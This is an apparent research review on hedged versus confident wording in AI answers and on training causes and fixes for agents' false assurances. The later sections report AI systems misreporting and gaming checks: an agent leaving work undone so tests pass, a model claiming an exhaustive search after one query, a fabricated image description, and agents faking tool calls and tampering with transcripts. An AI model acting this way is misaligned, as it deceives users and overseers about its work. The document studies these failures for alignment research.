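Neither kind of hedge significantly changed how capable or honest people thought the system was, but personal hedges made them want to use it less.

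The AI's low accuracy matters here too. In the group with impersonal hedges, people were correct more often on hedged answers than on unhedged ones when the AI was wrong (48.0% vs. 32.8%), but less often when it was right (83.1% vs. 94.8%). If people reacted the same way to a better AI, random impersonal hedges would do more harm than good once it was right more than about 57% of the time, and a useful medical system would have to be right much more often than that.

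### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old models, without looking anything up. Each person saw 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities.

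In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely the answers were to be right. Their estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60 for discrimination between right and wrong answers, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about accuracy that the explanations did not convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy.

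In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that described the model as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer. Each step from "not sure" to "sure" raised people's confidence. They were also more confident in GPT-3.5's long explanations (median 115 words) than in its short ones (median 34 words), and least confident in bare statements of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

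The extra text did not help people judge the answers. Discrimination was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements. This is relevant to agents because their reports often list many steps. In the report on the revenue workflow, the accurate list of offline checks may have made the claim "verified end-to-end" more convincing.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the responses where the two happened to agree. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

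Well-placed hedges did not improve these readers' own answers, although random hedges helped Kim and colleagues' participants. The main difference is probably that Kim's participants could search for the answer, since a warning improves a decision only if the reader can act on it.

### Changes in the strength of a belief

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 304 people in the United States. Each person read 24 statements, half of them factual claims and half opinions, and rated their belief in each from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response. The ratings could therefore show people becoming more or less sure without changing sides. The responses were brief or detailed, and their tone was hedged, plain or strongly confident. The strongly confident ones used phrases such as "undoubtedly" and "I can confidently say".

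On average, beliefs moved toward the AI's position by 10.6 points after a hedged response, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after a strongly confident one. Plain wording also made people more likely to change sides than hedged wording did, but strong wording had no significant effect on whether they changed sides. In the statistical model, a detailed response had an additional effect of about 3.7 points.

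Wu and colleagues compared plain and strong wording with hedged wording but not with each other, so strong wording may not be less persuasive than plain wording. Still, there is no sign that it is more persuasive. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that readers relied on plain statements about as often as on confident ones. An agent that wrote "the trade will make $0.03" might therefore mislead its user almost as much as one that added "risk-free".

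The AI in this experiment was always right about the factual claims, so a larger shift on those claims was an improvement. The results can't show whether strong wording also makes people accept errors.

### Confident explanations with missing steps

A confident tone might also discourage readers from looking for mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this by showing each of 800 people one picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI's moral verdict with a step-by-step explanation. Some explanations were sound, while the others contained a contradiction or an invented detail, or left out an important premise or step. The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version and "definitely" and "without doubt" in the confident one.

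Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments. The table shows the results for each tone, with sound and flawed explanations combined.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
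| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported errors less often when the tone was confident, but their agreement and trust barely changed, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the effect. The difference between the confident and neutral tones is statistically significant but modest. These figures combine sound and flawed explanations, so they don't show whether a confident tone made people worse at telling good reasoning from bad or just less inclined to object to anything.

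The type of error made a larger difference. People reported an error in 69.0% of explanations with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail, and 39.4% of those with something missing. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. A confident tone appeared to have the largest effect when something was missing.

An omitted premise is the closest equivalent in these experiments to an agent's unstated assumption, because nothing in the text reveals it. Park and colleagues note that some participants may have considered the missing steps too obvious to mention, so the 39.4% could partly reflect disagreement about what counts as an error. However, the experiment explicitly asked participants whether there was an error, while someone reading an agent's report at work gets no such reminder.

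### The strongest phrases

The best evidence on individual phrases comes from Zhou and colleagues, who asked people whether they would rely on an AI's answer that began with a given phrase.

| Start of the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
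| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the gap between "pretty sure" and "certain" is large. It is evidence that readers do not dismiss strong assurances as exaggeration, at least when they know nothing else about the answer. "I am certain" is weaker than "guaranteed" in one respect, because it describes the speaker's state of mind and does not promise an outcome.

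### Judging what an agent did

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes an experiment that is closer to the situation of someone reading an agent's report. In a puzzle, one partner describes which piece to place, and the other, an agent running on GPT-4.1, picks a piece and reports back. Only the agent can see the available pieces. The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people in the United Kingdom, who judged whether the agent had picked the right piece and chose whether to go ahead, undo the move, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The agent was right only about 36% of the time.

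Each person saw one of five versions. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of moves that people handled correctly, calculated from the two acceptance rates and the agent's 36% accuracy.

| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's original message | 79% | 78% | 42% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
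| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| The same, with hedges wherever the agent was unsure | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

People couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones when they saw only the original message. The agent often repeated its partner's vague description, which gave people nothing to compare. Adding a precise description reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and left acceptance of right moves almost unchanged. The description didn't make the agent sound less confident, but it gave people a specific claim to compare with the instruction.

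Accurately placed hedges helped further and worked about as well as letting people see the board. But the researchers placed the hedges using the correct answers, which an agent would not have.

In the more realistic version, the agent placed hedges using its own estimate of its uncertainty, and they identified wrong moves barely better than random. Of the 42 hedged moves, 69% were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. Much as in the invented example where every answer was hedged, people relied on the agent less but made no better decisions. They accepted right moves 49% of the time when those moves were hedged, compared with 87% when the same moves were shown without a hedge. This comparison rests on only 13 moves, and the overall differences between the self-placed hedges and the description alone were not statistically significant.

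These messages are much shorter than a typical agent's report, and people's choices had no effect on the game. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and a newer one might place its hedges better. The experiment still shows that hedges can help only if the agent places them roughly where it is likely to be wrong.

### What prompts people to check in real conversations

Participants in experiments are told to evaluate an answer. To see what people do unprompted, Biswas and Lin (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026) analyzed 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies from two public collections, using a language model to sort the replies. In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Of these replies, 28.7% either asked for evidence or confirmation ("checking") or disputed the answer ("challenging"), and the rest moved on.

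Users checked hedged answers slightly more often than other answers. After controlling for topic, model, answer length and similar factors, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high after a hedged answer as after other answers. The corresponding figure for challenging was 1.04. For example, if 10 users asked for evidence for every 70 who moved on after other answers, about 11 would ask for every 70 who moved on after a hedged one.

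Explicit suggestions to check something were more strongly associated with checking (1.23) and challenging (1.24), and partial refusals more strongly still (1.83 and 2.09). But the features of an answer predicted the reply poorly, worse than the topic, the purpose of the request and the stage of the conversation, which were also weak predictors. Much of the checking and challenging was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned more than 70% of the relevant answers.

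Models may hedge more on difficult questions, and people may check difficult answers more anyway, so hedges may not have caused the additional checking. The data also miss any checks that users made outside the conversation, such as internet searches, which were one of the main ways people responded to a hedge in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than 1.10.

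Many answers also gave users little to verify. About 32% appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, while only 1.3% included a web address. The 32% is probably too high, since only about two-thirds of the cases in a small manual check were genuine, but that error is far too small to explain the gap.

### The costs of hedging

Several of these findings support the view that agents should hedge sparingly. Personal hedges made people less inclined to use Kim and colleagues' search engine, and someone who gives up on a mostly accurate system may be worse off. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways of discouraging overreliance and found that only highlighting uncertain parts of the text lowered people's ratings of the model in every category. The paper warns that such methods can make people averse to the model's advice in general, when the aim is for them to use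 it selectively.

Hedges can also lead people to reject correct answers, as they did in the puzzle. If an agent adds the same caution to every answer, readers may treat it as legal boilerplate. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants suspected the system hedged to avoid responsibility or protect its reputation, although most thought it was having trouble with the particular question.

Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) in which a model's observed accuracy had more effect than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its advice. Learning from experience in this way would protect users from an agent that is often wrong, but it would do little against rare failures, such as those of the prediction-market trade.

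Most of these objections apply to hedges that express doubt without saying what the doubt is about. An agent could instead write, "You will make $0.03 if both markets use the same weather station, which I have not checked." This doesn't cast doubt on the rest of the analysis, and it gives the user one thing to look up. Agents could also use such caveats sparingly, because they would include them only for unverified assumptions that matter.

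None of these experiments tests that proposal directly, because none compares a general hedge with one that names an unchecked assumption, but some of the results make it plausible. Readers in the puzzle experiment did much better once they had a specific description to compare with the instruction. Park and colleagues' participants had the most trouble when a premise was missing, and naming the assumption would supply it. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that people who can check an answer will sometimes do so when it sounds unsure, and a named assumption should make checking quicker.

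*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found less encouraging results when it compared three ways of marking uncertainty in a model's answer: on individual words, on relations between parts of the answer, or on the answer as a whole. People's confidence in the model's answers did not differ significantly between these versions or from a version without marks. People who saw individual words marked agreed with the model more and were more confident in their own answers than those who saw relations marked. More precise marking therefore did not make people more skeptical. But a mark on a word does not tell the reader what might be wrong with it or how to find out, so the study only partly tests whether locating uncertainty precisely helps.

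Naming one assumption could also mislead users about the others. If a report names only the weather station as unchecked, a user may conclude that the agent has checked the fees, the deadlines and the rules for disputes. Researchers could measure this by giving people the same report with an assurance, a general hedge or a named assumption, and letting them look up the facts. Some of the reports would have to be wrong because of an assumption that the agent did not name.

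## Theory and training evidence on why models overstate certainty

Developers train models partly on human ratings, so people's reactions to confident wording matter during training as well as in use. If raters miss more errors in confident answers, training could teach models to sound confident. Scoring rules could have a similar effect, as could graders that see only part of the work. The research on these mechanisms measures wrong answers, ratings and how models present their work, but none of it counts words such as "guaranteed".

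### Scores that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident false statements to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns patterns from a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true. They show that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

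*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will produce false output on some inputs. It concludes that, if the proof is correct, developers should aim to manage and disclose errors. A model that may be wrong doesn't have to sound sure, since it can always answer "I don't know", so it is unclear why later training doesn't teach models to disclose their errors.

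Kalai and colleagues attribute models' overstated certainty to how tests are scored. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average if it answers and 0 if it declines, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. One is SWE-bench, in which a change to a program either passes the tests or fails.

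Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, answering is better than declining when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k* > 0, which means *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the tester sets *k*/(1 + *k*) equal to *t*, which gives

*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, 9 for 90% and 99 for 99%. Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. They want testers to state the threshold in the instructions so that a model can adjust to it. They also want testers to add it to the main benchmarks instead of creating more special tests for false statements.

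The prediction-market trade described earlier has a 4% chance of failing. At a threshold of 90%, an agent that predicts a profit expects 0.96 − 0.04 × 9 = 0.60 points and should answer. At 99%, it expects 0.96 − 0.04 × 99 = −3 points and should decline. This rule is much stricter near certainty than the Brier score, which barely distinguished 96% from 100%. But at the 99% threshold, one error cancels 99 right answers, so a tester needs a large number of questions to get a stable result.

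Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and did not train models under the two scoring rules to compare them. Current leading models' hallucination rates ranged from 4% to 59% in the Artificial Analysis tests, which suggests that the pressure to guess does not by itself determine how often a model hallucinates.

The theory also explains only why a model would guess instead of declining. It doesn't explain why the model would word the guess confidently, since the scoring it describes ignores wording, or why agents skip easy checks. If the score depends on the outcome, a check that makes success more likely is worth doing. Running the revenue workflow once, for example, would have exposed the fault in time to fix it. An agent gains from skipping such a check only if checking has a drawback or the grader can't detect the difference.

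### Graders who see only part of the work

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when these people see only part of what an agent did and must fill in the rest from their own beliefs.

In the main example, an agent installs software and can send error messages where nobody will read them. A person who reads a log with no message about one of the programs can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or hid a failed installation. If the person thinks hiding is unlikely, they will rate that log above one with a visible error, and training then teaches the agent to hide errors.

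Lang and colleagues prove a general result that follows from simple accounting. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate,

where the last two terms are the amounts by which people judge the agent's work too favorably or too harshly. Suppose training finds the behavior with the highest apparent value, and another behavior is truly better but looks worse. The trained behavior then has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the alternative, so either the overestimate has grown or the underestimate has shrunk. Lang and colleagues call the first result "deceptive inflation". They call the second "overjustification", because the agent sacrifices real performance to make a better impression, for example by filling the log with details that the person doesn't want.

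A hypothetical example shows how this could lead an agent to write "verified end-to-end". Suppose a grader wants to give 10 points for tested work, 6 for untested work that the agent admits is untested, and 0 for a false claim of testing. The grader sees only the agent's report, so if they believe that a share *b* of claims of testing are true, each claim earns 10*b* points on average. Claiming a test therefore scores higher than admitting there was none whenever *b* is above 60%. The claim earns the same score whether or not the agent ran the test, so any time or effort that testing takes is a reason to skip it.

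The problem would disappear if the grader knew exactly how the agent tended to behave and reasoned perfectly, but Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic. They confirmed their predictions in small simulations of software installation, which don't show how large the effect is in commercial training. They also left out cases where the agent itself tells the person what happened, and give the example of an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the value is rising. The same accounting should apply if the agent's report counts as part of what the person sees, but this extends their theory and they did not test it.

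### What human raters reward

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides evidence that confident wording can distort ratings. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, then asked crowdworkers, who could look facts up, to mark factual errors. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves, across five styles. The table leaves out refusals.

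| Style of answer | Marked as factually wrong by crowdworkers | Marked as factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' error rate was more than half of the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but less than a tenth of it for assertive answers. With about 60 checked answers per style, the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to two or three answers, so the experiment does not show that assertive answers were less accurate than ordinary ones. The difference between crowdworkers and researchers is much larger, although the researchers knew what they were testing.

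Assertive answers also tended to get higher ratings for overall quality (correlation 0.68). Zhou and colleagues found that raters slightly preferred plain text to text with expressions of certainty. These findings may be compatible, because a model can sound authoritative without writing "certainly", and raters may reward an assertive tone more than explicit expressions of certainty.

If raters reward convincing answers, training on their ratings could make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported this effect in two small models, one answering questions about long passages and the other writing programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. After the models were trained, people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the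 share of correct outputs barely rose. In one version of the question task, people accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, compared with 46.7% before training. The trained question-answering model invented supporting evidence or picked only the parts of the passage that favored its answer.

The study by Wen and colleagues is weak support for the theory because its result is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that they believe made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They call their counterevidence partial, but they consider the bugs serious enough to put the study's conclusions in doubt.

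The models in both studies are also much less capable than current ones, and developers now use both people and other models as graders. The findings show how training could have encouraged overconfidence, but not how much it does today.

### Suppressing internal signs of a grader

In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Mythos 5 and used a tool to translate its internal activity into short descriptions. In some coding tasks, these descriptions often referred to a grader, even though the model's visible text did not. Most of these references only acknowledged that a grader existed, but some suggested that the model was adapting its work to please one. The references became more common as training went on.

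To test whether this internal activity affected behavior, the researchers recorded it for the sentence "The Assistant is writing code:" and for versions stating that someone would grade the code or that the model was exploiting its grader. They used the differences to suppress the activity associated with grading while the model worked, but only weakly enough that the quality of the model's output hardly changed.

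The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed the user's instructions. Its behavior scores on these tasks also fell, as one would expect if graders had been rewarding these habits. Anthropic observed little change in the substance of the model's solutions.

This is good evidence that a model's internal representation of grading can affect how it presents its work. It doesn't show that graders caused false assurances, because Anthropic didn't measure those. A model's declaration that it followed instructions resembles an assurance, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of these were true. The graders apparently encouraged some hedging in these tasks, since flagging a judgment call is a kind of hedge. But a model could learn to flag trivial choices and still state an important guess as fact.

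The tested version also differed from the released model in important ways, and the model rarely mentioned graders when Anthropic's staff used it for real work. When the researchers rewrote training tasks to look more like real use, the three habits became less common, although references to graders fell only modestly. So something else about the training tasks must also have encouraged the habits.

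### Four possible explanations

Researchers have proposed several explanations for false or overconfident reports. These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Where false assurances should be most common | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards looking successful | Work that graders find hard to check | Graders that examine the work itself |
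| Agents skip checks to save effort | Long or tedious checks | Making checks easier or compulsory |
| Agents learned to report completion on tasks they always completed | Work that is longer or harder than the training tasks | Training on work that the agent leaves unfinished |
| Agents lack access to their own uncertainty | Any work they get wrong, even if the user asks about it | Outside evidence, since asking the agent won't help |

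Ryan Greenblatt argues for the reward explanation in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He describes a broad tendency to appear to have done well, which he calls "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes mainly to how training grades hard-to-check tasks. In one case, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running several jobs at once. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. It described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had done the conversion, it acknowledged that it had not.

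Greenblatt also noticed, with less confidence, that agents avoided end-to-end tests and wrote narrow ones that were almost sure to pass. Saving effort alone would not explain a preference for tests that pass. However, he relied mainly on his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, did not count how often each behavior occurred, and often gave the models unusually hard tasks with little supervision. He saw about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, so he did not regard them as permanent. OpenAI's account of its earlier o3 model also supports the training explanation, since it attributes the problem to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

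Models probably leave some work undone to save effort. Anthropic describes a case in which a user told Mythos 5 to take its time and search a knowledge base exhaustively. The model ran one search and declared that no relevant papers existed. It had 2.43 million tokens (pieces of text) left in its budget, but a tool that describes its internal activity suggested that it was concerned about running out. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which agents trained on short tasks stopped early even when they could have continued.

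But saving effort does not explain the false report, because writing "I read 74 of the 240 proofs" takes no more work than writing "I read all 240". In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, splitting the work among subagents did not make reports on incomplete reviews more honest. Some of the missing checks in the Anthropic sessions, such as comparing two times, were also so easy that saving effort is a poor reason for skipping them.

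A habit learned on easy tasks could explain the reports better. If an agent always finishes its work during training, "I reviewed everything" is always true, so the agent never learns to say it only when the work is done. The habit would produce false reports only later, when finishing becomes difficult. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation alongside the reward explanation but test neither. They found that agents claimed a complete review about as often when they had read less than a tenth of the material as when they had read nearly all of it. That fits a habit of ending every report the same way and is hard to explain as agents overlooking a few files, but agents trying to look successful could produce the same result.

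The way training assigns rewards could reinforce this habit. Developers often give a single score to an entire run, including every sentence in the agent's report. Suppose 80% of untested workflows happen to work, and the score depends on whether they do. An agent that always writes "verified end-to-end" without testing will then earn full marks 80% of the time, and the score will reinforce the false claim along with the successful work, even if the grader never reads the claim.

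The remaining explanation is that agents can't tell what they don't know. The evidence for this varies by task. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, models' internal probabilities helped predict whether their quiz answers were correct. Kaddour and colleagues collected agents' estimates of their success on programming tasks, and these were not much better than chance for distinguishing successes from failures. Agents may therefore have usable signals about single facts but much weaker ones about long tasks.

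Agents have access to some of the information they leave out of their reports. Greenblatt found that a model that had claimed to be finished would typically admit it wasn't as soon as he asked whether it had completed all the instructions. The answer was in its transcript. However, the question may have prompted the model to look for something it hadn't considered when it wrote the report, so its admission doesn't show that it knew the report was false at the time.

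No single explanation covers all the ways agents overstate certainty. When an agent states a guess as fact, the most direct explanation is scoring that rewards guessing. When it claims to have run a check that it never ran, a better explanation is that graders see only the report or give one score to the whole run. When it leaves out a condition that the outcome depends on, the cause may be simpler. An agent that never thought of the condition had no doubt to report, whatever its graders rewarded.

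An experiment could separate some of these causes by training two copies of a model on the same tasks with equally long runs, one with a grader that sees only the report and the other with a grader that also sees the transcript. If the copy whose grader saw the transcript made far fewer false claims, that would support the reward explanation. Adding tasks that the agents can't finish would test whether they had learned to report completion out of habit.

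### Whether intent is necessary

None of these explanations requires an intent to deceive. Training makes behavior that precedes a high score more likely, whatever caused the behavior. In the theory by Lang and colleagues, an agent can end up misleading people simply because misleading behavior earns better ratings. An agent can also overstate certainty because it skips a check, repeats a habit or fails to notice a doubt. Greenblatt, too, attributes what he saw to learned habits and motivated reasoning rather than deliberate sabotage.

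Intent to deceive would require at least that the agent represented a claim as false and made it to get the user to believe it. One of Anthropic's tests may provide evidence of the first condition. Mythos 5 described an image in detail although it had received only a placeholder, and a tool for reading its internal activity repeatedly indicated that the description was fabricated. Anthropic warns that the tool's output can be false. Even accurate output would show only that the model associated its answer with fabrication, not why it gave that answer.

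Other behavior is harder to explain as a habit. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an evaluation organization, into an incident in which agents trying to cheat on a test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents expected the test's scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. This case is far more extreme than an ordinary report that says "verified", but it shows that a transcript is reliable evidence of a check only if the agent cannot alter it.

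## Training methods that reward matching confidence to evidence

Models may learn to guess and sound sure because training scores ignore confidence. If so, developers can try scoring confidence too. Some researchers reward a model for stating accurate probabilities, or for wording that helps a reader judge its answer. OpenAI has rewarded models for admitting failures. Most of this work measures confidence in answers to quiz questions, and OpenAI's concerns false reports about a model's own conduct, but none of it measures how often agents write "guaranteed".

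### Adding confidence to the reward

Developers often train reasoning models by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence *q*, from 0 to 1, with each answer. They then subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that claims certainty earns 1 point when it is right and loses 1 when it is wrong.

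Suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being right. The average reward is then

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

Any gap between *q* and *p* lowers the expected reward, so the best *q* is *p*, which earns *p*². At *p* = 0.7, stating a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 points on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.40. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

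That last property depends on the choice of penalty. The logarithmic score, a common alternative, sets the penalty at −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, where *q* is the stated confidence. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would score better by giving that instead. Damani and colleagues prove that penalties with an upper limit, such as the Brier score, avoid this problem if they are weighted suitably against correctness.

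Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights, was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. One of these paragraphs was removed from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. It was then tested on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Test questions | Training | Accuracy | Discrimination | Calibration error |
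|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets | None | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Six other sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Six other sets | Correctness and confidence | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong. Its calibration error was 0.37, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary training had in effect produced a model that guaranteed every answer, since its results on HotpotQA and the other sets are exactly what a model would get by always stating 100% confidence.

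The new reward lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on HotpotQA and by 0.2 points, from 72.9% to 72.7%, in a separate experiment on mathematics. These small drops are weak support for the objection that calibration makes models less capable. Stated confidence can also improve accuracy. When Damani and colleagues took several answers to each question and weighted each vote by its stated confidence, the chosen answers were more accurate than those from an ordinary majority vote.

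One version did lose accuracy. Before its mathematics training, the researchers showed it 500 worked examples of how to discuss uncertainty. This gave it the best calibration of any version, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples. They suspect the examples made the model lose some of its earlier knowledge.

Telling a model to think about its uncertainty helped much less than training it with the new reward. The instruction lowered the calibration error of the model rewarded only for correctness from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward reached 0.09 even when the researchers told it not to think about its uncertainty.

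Like the Brier score, the reward penalizes overconfidence too weakly near certainty, the range in which agents give assurances. A developer who mainly wanted to prevent unwarranted use of the word "guaranteed" would want a harsher penalty in that range, such as the one Kalai and colleagues propose for high confidence thresholds.

### Confidence that stays near the top

A better reward helps only if the model tries different levels of confidence during training. Wang and colleagues used the same reward on Qwen3-8B, a model that already reasoned before answering and almost always stated high confidence. Its calibration error fell because it moved between a few high values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy, but its discrimination (how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) did not improve.

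Wang and colleagues show mathematically why this happens. Training adjusts the probability of stating a particular confidence value in proportion to how often the model already states it, so a model that almost never writes "30%" has almost no chance to learn that "30%" would have scored better. Damani and colleagues did see discrimination improve, possibly because they started from a model that had not yet been through this kind of training.

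The proposed fix, CalibSFT, gives the model practice at stating a full range of confidence values before training with the reward begins. The researchers collect 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 60%, so the target is 80% for the right responses and 30% for the wrong ones. They select equal numbers of examples for each target. The model learns confidence from all the selected examples but copies the reasoning only from the right ones.

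With this preparation, calibration and discrimination improved under all five reward methods tested, while accuracy stayed similar. The tests used 16 sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions and did not include agents' tasks.

### From percentages to phrases

Users mostly read words, and a model that has learned to state well-calibrated percentages may still hedge poorly in words. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how far the skill carries over from percentages to words. They also train with the Brier score, but they compute it for every confidence figure from 0 to 100 that the model might have written and weight each score by the model's probability of writing that figure. The method therefore needs only one answer per question. Training took four minutes and used 2,000 questions.

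The average calibration error across five sets of questions fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a small Llama model, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model of similar size.

The researchers then asked the Llama model to express its uncertainty in words, which it had not been trained to do. It produced sentences such as "I'd say it's likely but not guaranteed". GPT-4o estimated the confidence that each answer implied, and the calibration error based on these estimates was 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the untrained model. Training on numerical confidence therefore also improved the calibration of verbal confidence, though by much less. These estimates came from a model rather than from people, and Li and colleagues leave open whether the skill extends to more complex conversations.

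Another approach leaves the trained model unchanged and edits its answers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate confidence in an answer, for example by checking how many of 20 attempts agree with it. They correct this estimate using questions with known results, then look up hedging phrases that readers would associate with that level of confidence. A second model rewrites the answer using those phrases.

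When the confidence estimate came from agreement between attempts, the rewriting reduced calibration error by 45% to 59%, depending on the set of questions. It worked better than telling the model to hedge. But these tests used three small language models in place of readers, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the wording can be no better than the confidence estimate behind it. For example, if all 20 attempts share an unchecked assumption, their agreement won't prompt the editor to add a hedge.

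### Rewarding a reader's judgment

The experiments on readers suggest a different training signal, based on whether the wording leads someone to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) used a second model as the reader. They collected ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions and removed the answer itself from each response, so the simulated reader had to react to the wording.

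They then trained the first model to prefer outcomes in a set order. Right answers that the reader accepted and wrong answers that the reader rejected tied for first. Right answers that the reader rejected came next. Wrong answers that the reader accepted came last, whereas ordinary human ratings can reward such convincing mistakes.

The researchers also asked five people who did not know the correct answers to judge the models' answers. These judges accepted 17 wrong answers from the trained model, compared with 32 from the untrained one, and almost the same number of right answers (30 and 31). The study is small, and better hedging probably accounts for only part of the improvement, because in the automated tests the trained model declined to answer about 25% of the questions, compared with less than 1% before training.

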